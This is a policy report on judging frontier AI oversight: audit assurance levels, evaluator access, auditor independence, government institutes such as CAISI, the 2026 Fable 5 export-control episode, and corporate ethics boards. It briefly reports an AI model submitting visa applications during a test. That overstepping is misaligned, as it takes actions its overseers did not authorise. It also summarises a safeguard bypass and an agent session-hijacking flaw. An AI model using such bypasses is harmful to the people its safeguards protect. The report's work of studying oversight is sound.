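An audit of a frontier developer could range from three weeks of prompting a model to years of access to the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell such audits apart. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and now works at AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI and would gain from more demand for audits.

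| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1m or more |
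| 3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible, but guessed that the third might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon.

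The Accord doesn't settle which of these levels an audit must reach. A developer could satisfy it by hiring a firm for a three-week test or by opening its records for years, and in either case could truthfully say it had an external auditor. A typical finding at the first level would be that the auditor, in three weeks of testing, saw no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment of the company.

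An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the rest. A developer may have strong safeguards on its best-known product while its staff use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. It may connect a model to a new tool, or relax a filter, a week after the auditor leaves. Or it may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. An adviser should therefore read an audit's scope before its conclusions, and check which systems and versions the auditor tested, and when.

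Whether an audit can report failure also depends on its criteria. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on a sufficiently detailed set for frontier AI, and that developers' own claims are often too vague to verify. They want auditors to choose their own measures rather than confirm the company's, and suggest that auditors record their questions and standards of success before seeing any results. An auditor that did this couldn't quietly lower the standard after a model failed. Local Law 144 specified the calculation auditors had to make, which made reports comparable, but it set no minimum score, so no result could count as a failure.

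### How much time and access evaluators get

Brundage and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience, also describe what outside evaluators of frontier models could do at the end of 2025. Most could only send a model prompts and read its answers, as any customer can. Those with early access rarely received it more than a few weeks before release and often had only days to finish their tests, whereas aircraft certification takes months.

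Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documents about how the company had trained it. Some companies changed a model during the evaluation, which made earlier results useless, or allowed so few queries that testing became very slow. Companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on the evaluators' questions. A model trained on those questions may do well on the same test later without being any safer.

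A few evaluators had more access. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their audit levels. For another analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document so it could say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. But the deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of, including in tests by government institutes, was a limited set of internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model without its usual refusals, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

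Practice may have improved since, and Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators, who should see much more. An adviser can check whether other developers have followed by asking when the auditor received the final version of a model, when it delivered its findings, and when the company released the model. If the auditor had the final version for only four days, a clean report is weak evidence against dangers that take weeks to uncover.

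Advance notice can spoil a test even when there is plenty of time. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls for the day. A developer that knows which accounts belong to an evaluator could watch those accounts more closely. An evaluator testing whether the developer detects misuse therefore needs accounts the developer can't recognise. Using them for realistic misuse may break the developer's terms of service, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

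### Developers' reasons for restricting access

Some of the restrictions have good reasons behind them. Brundage and colleagues set out the main ones:

- **Theft and sabotage.** Every person with access to model weights or security plans is another possible source of a leak.
- **Commercial secrets.** An auditor that works for several developers might carry one company's methods to another.
- **Legal limits.** Privacy law restricts access to some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from certain information.
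- **Dangerous details.** A model's answers about nuclear technology, for instance, can be sensitive in themselves.

These reasons are much better grounds for controlling how an auditor handles information than for withholding it. An auditor can work on the company's premises, use its monitored computers, and take away only notes. In mergers, "clean teams" already study a rival's secrets while staying out of any decision those secrets could influence. Technical solutions are less mature. OpenMined, which develops software for working with private data, has tested a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that protects both the model and the evaluator's questions. The tests used only small models not in commercial use.

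The argument about theft is the hardest to dismiss. Model weights are very valuable, and the people best able to audit a developer are often those its competitors would like to hire. A developer might reasonably refuse to let weights leave its building, or limit the number of auditors who work with them. It would have more trouble explaining why an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't read the minutes of a meeting about whether to release a model.

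When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors may do. A simpler rule would require the auditor to list in its public report everything it asked for and did not get. The company could still refuse, but customers and officials would know about it.

### Who may publish, and who checks the auditor

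Evaluators usually work for developers under confidential contracts, and a developer can influence when an evaluation happens, what it covers and whether anyone reads the results. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with evaluators, which makes it easier to see what the evaluators were free to say.

Publishing an audit in full would sometimes be a mistake, because details of a successful attack could help others repeat it, and a developer could train its model to pass a test whose questions were public. A sensible contract would let the auditor publish its conclusions without the company's permission, after giving the company a chance to correct factual errors and request redactions. The auditor could then say, as METR did, whether the redactions were reasonable. Auditors in Gujarat sent their reports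 to the regulator as well as to the plant, so a plant could not keep a bad report from the regulator.

Evaluators who take no money from developers still depend on them for access. Philanthropists now fund part of the work, which reduces the need for developers' fees. But an evaluator that exists only to test frontier models has a lot to lose if a developer stops inviting it, and may soften its findings to avoid that. Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. They recommend none in particular because there is little evidence on how well each would work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Accord sets the same deadline for companies to hire their own auditors.

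Selling other services to a client can also compromise an auditor's independence. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting. Andersen stood to lose both fees if it displeased Enron, and it sometimes checked work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted such consulting and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies.

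Auditors in other fields also limit how much of their income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This is difficult in frontier AI because there are few potential clients. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and had no other work would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need other work to stay under the limit, and a specialist non-profit might find that harder than a large accounting firm.

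Brundage and colleagues want a similar inspection board for AI auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. The board's methods would matter more than its formal powers. The regulator in Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors, but this deterred few until someone began repeating their measurements. Inspectors of US financial auditors have repeatedly found audit firms that followed procedures mechanically and risked missing larger problems. An AI board that only read auditors' files could make the same mistake, so it should also rerun a sample of their tests.

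### Who counts as an auditor under the Accord

In November 2026, two people from the audit trade objected to the Accord's vagueness. Desai (2026) points out in the *Fortune* article *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for independent assessment without saying who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

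Both firms stand to gain. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the *Fortune* article discloses, and a rule limiting this work to accredited firms would exclude some of its competitors. Specialists such as METR would have to spend time and money getting accredited, even though they might know far more about frontier models. Critics suspect developers of seeking the same kind of advantage, on a larger scale, when they ask for regulation.

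The objection is still correct, as the Accord's text shows, and critics who don't sell audits have reached similar conclusions. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Wheeler writes that the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

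The commercial interest is easier to see in the remedy Desai recommends: minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. These would help, particularly the review, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Requiring qualifications keeps out auditors who don't know how to find problems, but does much less about those who don't want to find them. Vehicle inspectors in New York needed a state licence, and Gujarat's auditors met minimum qualifications but misreported anyway.

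A strict definition could also leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people to test frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Illinois law now requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. The EU's code of practice allows for the shortage by requiring outside evaluation only if a developer can find a qualified evaluator. This exception is realistic for now, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard for one.

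Joint audits would ease the shortage. An accounting or security firm could examine records and controls while a specialist laboratory tested the models, with one of them legally responsible for the whole report. Desai also thinks both kinds of expertise are necessary. For the first few years, a drafter could accept such partnerships without full accreditation, provided neither partner had helped design the controls being audited. The drafter could also require any developer that claimed it had found no suitable auditor to publish a notice naming the firms it had approached.

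## Judging a government AI safety institute

A government AI safety institute does not depend on developers' fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that makes private auditors lenient. It may still depend on developers for access to their models, and on ministers for its budget, director and instructions. An adviser can check six features before relying on an institute's findings.

| Feature | What to check | What goes wrong without it |
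|---|---|---|
| Access | Can it demand models and records by law? | The developer decides what it tests, and when |
| Delay | Can it, or someone who listens to it, hold back a release? | A bad result is only advice |
| Publication | Can it publish without a company's or minister's consent? | Outsiders may never hear of a failure |
| Staff | Can it pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models? | It relies on the companies' experts |
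| Budget | Does its money come from a source that is hard to cut off? | A minister can punish an unwelcome finding |
| Staff moves | Do rules cover officials' past and future employers? | Officials may judge a company they came from or hope to join |

Strength in one feature can partly make up for weakness in another. An institute that can't delay a release still has some influence if it can publish a warning beforehand.

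### Two institutes and their new names

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, launched the UK AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the same time, the Biden administration set up a US counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

In February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, which the government said would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes this as a move towards "innovation" over "safety". According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the commerce secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government.

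Developers had reason to welcome both changes, but that does not prove they asked for either. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 hostile to its predecessor's AI policy, which is enough to explain the American change. The British case is less clear. The British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services on the same day it announced the institute's new name, and it signed an agreement with OpenAI that July. The institute is part of the department that made both agreements, so it tests models from companies that its own department wants to work with.

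A new name is also a poor guide to an institute's work. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept testing models, although people had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

### Access by agreement

Both institutes get access to unreleased models by agreement with developers. At Bletchley, Sunak announced that leading developers would let governments test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet given the British institute this access. An Anthropic co-founder told Politico that pre-release testing was hard to put into practice. According to *Time*, Google gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after the public release.

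Access has improved since. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and CAISI renegotiated them before adding Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta, in May 2026. NIST reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets evaluators see what a model can do if someone gets past its refusals. Few private evaluators had such access at the end of 2025. But a developer that dislikes the results can still offer less access next time.

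### What the institutes' tests have changed

The best-documented effects are on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and it redesigned part of the system in response.

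These results show that the institutes' staff can find problems that developers missed. The results are weaker evidence that the institutes are independent, because both companies wanted to fix the flaws and neither reported delaying a launch. A finding that would cost a developer months of sales would be a harder test of that independence.

Outsiders can't tell how often that happens. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. It has published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but most of its findings on American models remain private. It has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but an institute that wanted to protect American companies would also criticise them in private and foreign ones in public. Congress could require CAISI to publish the name of each released model it tested, the dates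 of access and a short verdict.

CAISI's supporters in Congress may not press for this. Senator Ted Budd's June letter (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*) calls for the centre to do more research, partly because it helps American model developers compete. An institute whose political support depends on being useful to the industry will find it harder to publish something that hurts the industry.

### Money and people

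The British institute has had a budget of about £66m a year. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* puts CAISI's operating budget for 2026 at $10m, unchanged for two years. That figure comes from a company blog and is worth confirming with the Commerce Department. If it is right, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 16 to 33 audits at the lowest level that Brundage and colleagues describe. Other agencies also lend CAISI evaluators, so it can do more than its budget alone would allow.

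The British institute has advertised research posts paying up to about £145,000, which is high for a civil servant but far below what a frontier developer can offer. It has still hired experienced people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such hires are hard to avoid because so few people elsewhere have the skills. Staff also move from institutes to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after signing the government's testing agreement with the company.

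In 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned within about three months, according to the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), and NIST's director took over as acting head.

A recusal rule would have been a better safeguard. It could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic for a fixed period, though that would have been awkward for the head of a body with so few companies to test. The same rule would have applied to someone from Google or xAI. When officials decide case by case which past employers disqualify someone, they can punish a company they dislike.

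### How the June 2026 testing framework works

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave security agencies the leading role in testing frontier models. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
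2. The NSA's director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order gives the Commerce Department a consulting role in designing the process, but it does not name the department or CAISI among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold.

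Much of the process is secret. The benchmark is classified, officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and nondisclosure terms protect what developers hand over. The administration has not published the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to learn what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on. Six weeks later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

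Two commentators on the website Just Security disagree about the order's main defect. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) considers it a workable start that should have been mandatory. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Events over the following weeks supported Heath's concern, because the government compelled a developer to withdraw its models without using the framework.

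### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

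The order had stated that nothing in its testing section authorised compulsory licensing, but it didn't change agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. So although CAISI can't stop a release, its parent department can use export controls to do so.

The controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of its concern. In later tests, the company found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Johnson, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, agrees that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge.

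In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official instead blames the export controls on Anthropic's unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier because, according to the White House, a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had got access to Mythos. That would be a more conventional reason for an export control than Amazon's report. Since the letter gave no details, outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

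On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had found inadequate.

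The episode also showed that a foreign institute can lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, even when the developer is cooperative. Read literally, the ban covered most of the British institute's staff, who had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic had already told the European Commission that it needed American permission to share Mythos, according to a CNBC report cited by PPC Land.

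### Political pressure and favouritism

Regulatory capture poorly explains what happened to Anthropic, which lost its best products for almost three weeks. Later that month, the government also asked Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

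Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's post *What Should Be Done* (2026) agrees and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a developer must do to get approval. That is worse for a company than a strict licence with published conditions, because the company can't prepare to meet a standard it doesn't know.

A developer can try to please the officials who make decisions about it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions Anthropic's federal contracts and planned share sale as reasons to seek better relations with the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside its evaluators. It also offered to contribute tests for the government to use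 on other companies.

These offers may well improve testing, but they would also give one developer influence over how the government judges its competitors, and put its staff in daily contact with officials. Political pressure can thus create the close relationship in which capture later develops. An adviser could miss this if they treat a government's harshness towards a company as proof of independence.

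Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Suppose two developers submit similar models in the same month, and officials clear one in five days but take 30 over the other. The second model may have done worse on the tests, or its developer's chief executive may have criticised the president. If the threshold and results are secret, outsiders can't tell which. The delayed developer has little reason to complain while it waits, and the order creates no rights that it could enforce in court. Officials could also show favouritism in choosing trusted partners, since a company with early access can find and fix its own security flaws before its competitors can fix theirs.

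This worry has some basis. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal court blocked the label on the grounds that it was retaliation for protected speech. Johnson reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, saw the June controls as an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

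Officials need to keep the test questions secret, but that does not justify withholding the list of participating companies, the time limits, the grounds for delaying a release or the way to appeal. Publishing these details would make both pressure and favouritism easier to spot.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, in early October. Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) reports that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

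Before that meeting, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their systems. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the instruction came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. Michael is building a reporting system that should give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and similar problems. Clayton and the national cyber director run a separate group on the Accord.

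An instruction to report is useful only if companies know what counts as an incident, how soon they must report it and what happens if they don't. California and New York already set reporting deadlines by law. Stan cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the task force's first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Without a law, companies may obey mainly because they fear what else the government could do to them. That fear could also discourage reporting, since a prompt report might give officials a reason to withdraw the developer's model. A statute could protect companies from punishment for reporting an incident while leaving them responsible for the incident itself.

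The leaders' backgrounds suggest different attitudes toward AI developers. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders back Leading the Future. That is a good reason to ask whether he will stay out of decisions affecting the firm's investments. Ferguson has questioned developers' motives. Michael's department tried to blacklist Anthropic, and he will now design the system through which Anthropic reports its failures.

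The task force has also asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, for a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Anyone assessing the report should find out who writes it and whether any of them have a financial interest in the companies it discusses.

### Writing the tests with the companies

Helping to define what an institute measures is a more subtle form of influence. OpenAI published a proposal for a stronger CAISI on 2 June, the same day as Trump's order. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, goes through the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and, once CAISI has enough expertise, to require that it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes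 but not block a release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block releases.

OpenAI's version also sets a deadline, after which the developer may release the model without penalty even if CAISI has not finished. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has four teams, each of which needs 30 days per model. If five developers submit models in the same week, one model goes out untested. A developer that expected a bad result could choose to submit in a busy week. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead, or matching its funding to the workload. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100m a year, ten times the reported current budget.

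The problem of measurement is harder to solve with money. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI track progress towards recursive self-improvement, but there is no agreed way to measure it. CAISI would develop the methods with developers and others, partly from data the developers supply. Khan writes, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." For example, a law might impose extra safeguards once AI does half of a company's research. If AI wrote 90% of a company's code but people directed nearly every project, the law would apply under a test that counted code but not under one that counted projects, so whoever chose the test would decide whether the company was covered.

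The same problem has already come up with jailbreaks. After the export controls, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The first criterion is how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools, including weaker models, don't. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low, because weaker models could find the same flaws. The criterion is sensible, and a shared scale might have prevented an unnecessary ban. But Anthropic is helping to write a standard that would probably have rated the reason for withdrawing its own model as minor.

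Developers have most of the expertise, so leaving them out would not work. Khan would let them contribute but wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Khan also questions why OpenAI's proposal relies on certified private assessors when there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess that few themselves, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors.

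CAISI could also check each proposed test by running it on every frontier developer's models before adopting it. If a test suggested by one company consistently favoured that company's models, CAISI would need to find out whether those models were safer or whether the test measured something the company had already optimised for.

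## Judging an ethics board or a board safety committee

An auditor or a government institute can warn that a model is dangerous, but the company usually decides whether to release it. Companies have set up several kinds of bodies to influence such decisions. The names of these bodies don't reliably show what powers they have, so an adviser should ask each the same four questions.

| Body | Who appoints and removes its members? | What do they see? | What can they stop? | To whom do they owe legal duties? |
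|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | Usually management | What management shows them | Nothing, though they can object or resign | Usually nobody, beyond any contract with the company |
| Internal ethics team | Management | Products and data, if product teams cooperate | A launch, if the release process requires their approval | The company, as its employees |
| Outside trust | Whoever the trust's documents name | What the company agrees to share | Usually nothing directly, though it may choose directors | The purpose written into the trust |
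| Committee of directors | The full board | Any company record relevant to their job | Whatever the board has empowered them to stop | The company and its shareholders |

The committee of directors has the strongest legal position, but its duties are to the company, not the public. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so being harmed by a model doesn't give someone the right to bring such a suit.

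### Advisory boards at Google and Axon

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work, with four meetings planned that year. One member withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Under this pressure, Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The case is therefore little evidence of whether advice works, but a body that management can abolish nine days after announcing it is unlikely to restrain management.

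Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and at first listened to it. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to do so. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop such drones for use in schools.

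Board members objected publicly, and Smith paused the project on 5 June. The next day, nine of the 12 members announced their resignations. The board had no power to stop the drones, but its members' objections made the plan much harder to defend. Smith may also have been reacting to the wider public outcry.

The board's earlier success did not last. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, a use the board had advised against. By then Axon had replaced the board with another advisory council. The company had followed the board's advice for six years, so the board did have an effect, but nothing obliged Axon to continue.

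### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses principles, boards or ethics staff to look responsible without changing its decisions. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge about a European Union expert group on AI that he belonged to. He complained that the group's guidelines had dropped its "red lines", the uses of AI it would have ruled out entirely. Such a body can do more harm than good if it persuades legislators that a law is unnecessary.

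Defenders of weak bodies reply that they can still bring problems to light and make it more expensive to ignore them. Suppose a launch is worth $50m to a company, but it would lose $150m in business if outsiders learned that it had overruled its ethics board. The company does better to stop the launch if the chance of their finding out is above one in three. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only $15m and the company goes ahead. If the board is allowed to publish its objection, the company faces the full $150m loss and does better to stop.

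The reply is much stronger for a board that can speak publicly than for one bound to secrecy. It is weaker when more money is at stake. Publication would not stop the launch if it were worth $500m, and a frontier developer's main model can be worth far more than that. An adviser should therefore find out whether members may publish without permission, and look for at least one decision the company would have made differently without them.

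### What company ethics staff could change

An internal team works closer to products than an outside board does. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is the best account of what such teams achieve. It draws on interviews, conducted between February and July 2023, with 26 people who worked on AI ethics, or recently had, at eight technology companies in the United States.

The teams had often succeeded in setting up procedures. Some companies required a review before release, with risk documents and named approvers for each stage. Some had built measurements of fairness or offensive language into the systems that engineers used to test products. But the staff had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely disrupts a product team's work, but fixing it can delay a launch or require removing a feature.

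A company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures brought in a scientist to reduce the risks of an important product three months before its launch. The scientist was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive uses of a generative AI product. The product team kept the disputed feature, which it considered a selling point, and accepted more cautious recommendations elsewhere. The ethics team made the product somewhat safer, but the product team decided which recommendations to accept.

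Staff had more success when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product defect or a response to a public crisis. Legal risk worked best. One interviewee said that one lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Concerns that fitted none of these categories rarely led to action. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software term "minimum viable product", which means the most basic version worth releasing.

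The interviews partly support both sides of the argument about ethics washing. The work changed some products, and a fix made during a crisis could grow into a permanent project. But interviewees working on generative AI at different companies said that staff had already found some of the problems that made the news after a release, and that their employers had not given those problems priority.

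Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only ethics staff, and product managers might describe the same disputes differently. They found interviewees through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals, and half of the interviewees worked at social media companies. A frontier developer's safety team may have more authority, since many of its colleagues joined because of safety. But the same questions apply, and the first is whether a launch can go ahead without the team's approval. It also matters who can cut the team's budget, since several interviewees had lost their jobs or feared they would.

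### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020, can overrule the company only on whether to remove or restore particular posts. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected other members with them. A separate trust pays the board and formally appoints and removes its members. Meta committed $130m to the trust in 2019 and another $150m in 2022. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish a ruling it dislikes, but the board will eventually need more of Meta's money.

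Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Meta then limited the suspension to two years. By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations and reported that Meta had carried out, or was carrying out, about three-quarters of them. That is a good record for an advisory power, though minor clarifications and major reforms count equally in that figure.

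In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Its Oversight Board could reverse the company's decisions on individual posts, but had no power to stop either policy change. In April, the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights.

A safety body at an AI developer could have the same weakness. If it can block a model that crosses a danger threshold but can only advise on where to set the threshold, management can avoid a block by raising the threshold.

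### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On 17 November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so and owed their duties to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to lose money because the dismissal put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

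The dismissal is weaker evidence that a board can't stop a frontier developer than people often claim. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety, and the directors had given employees very little explanation. A board that paused one model and published a serious test result might get more support than one that dismissed a popular chief executive without giving details.

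Directors can delay a release only if they know about it beforehand. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left in the episode, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

In May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of what was now a committee of independent directors. The company said that the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. OpenAI strengthened this arrangement in October 2025, when it reorganised its business and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. Under the terms they negotiated:

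- the committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and can halt a model's release
- its chair does not sit on the board of the company that sells the models
- that company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

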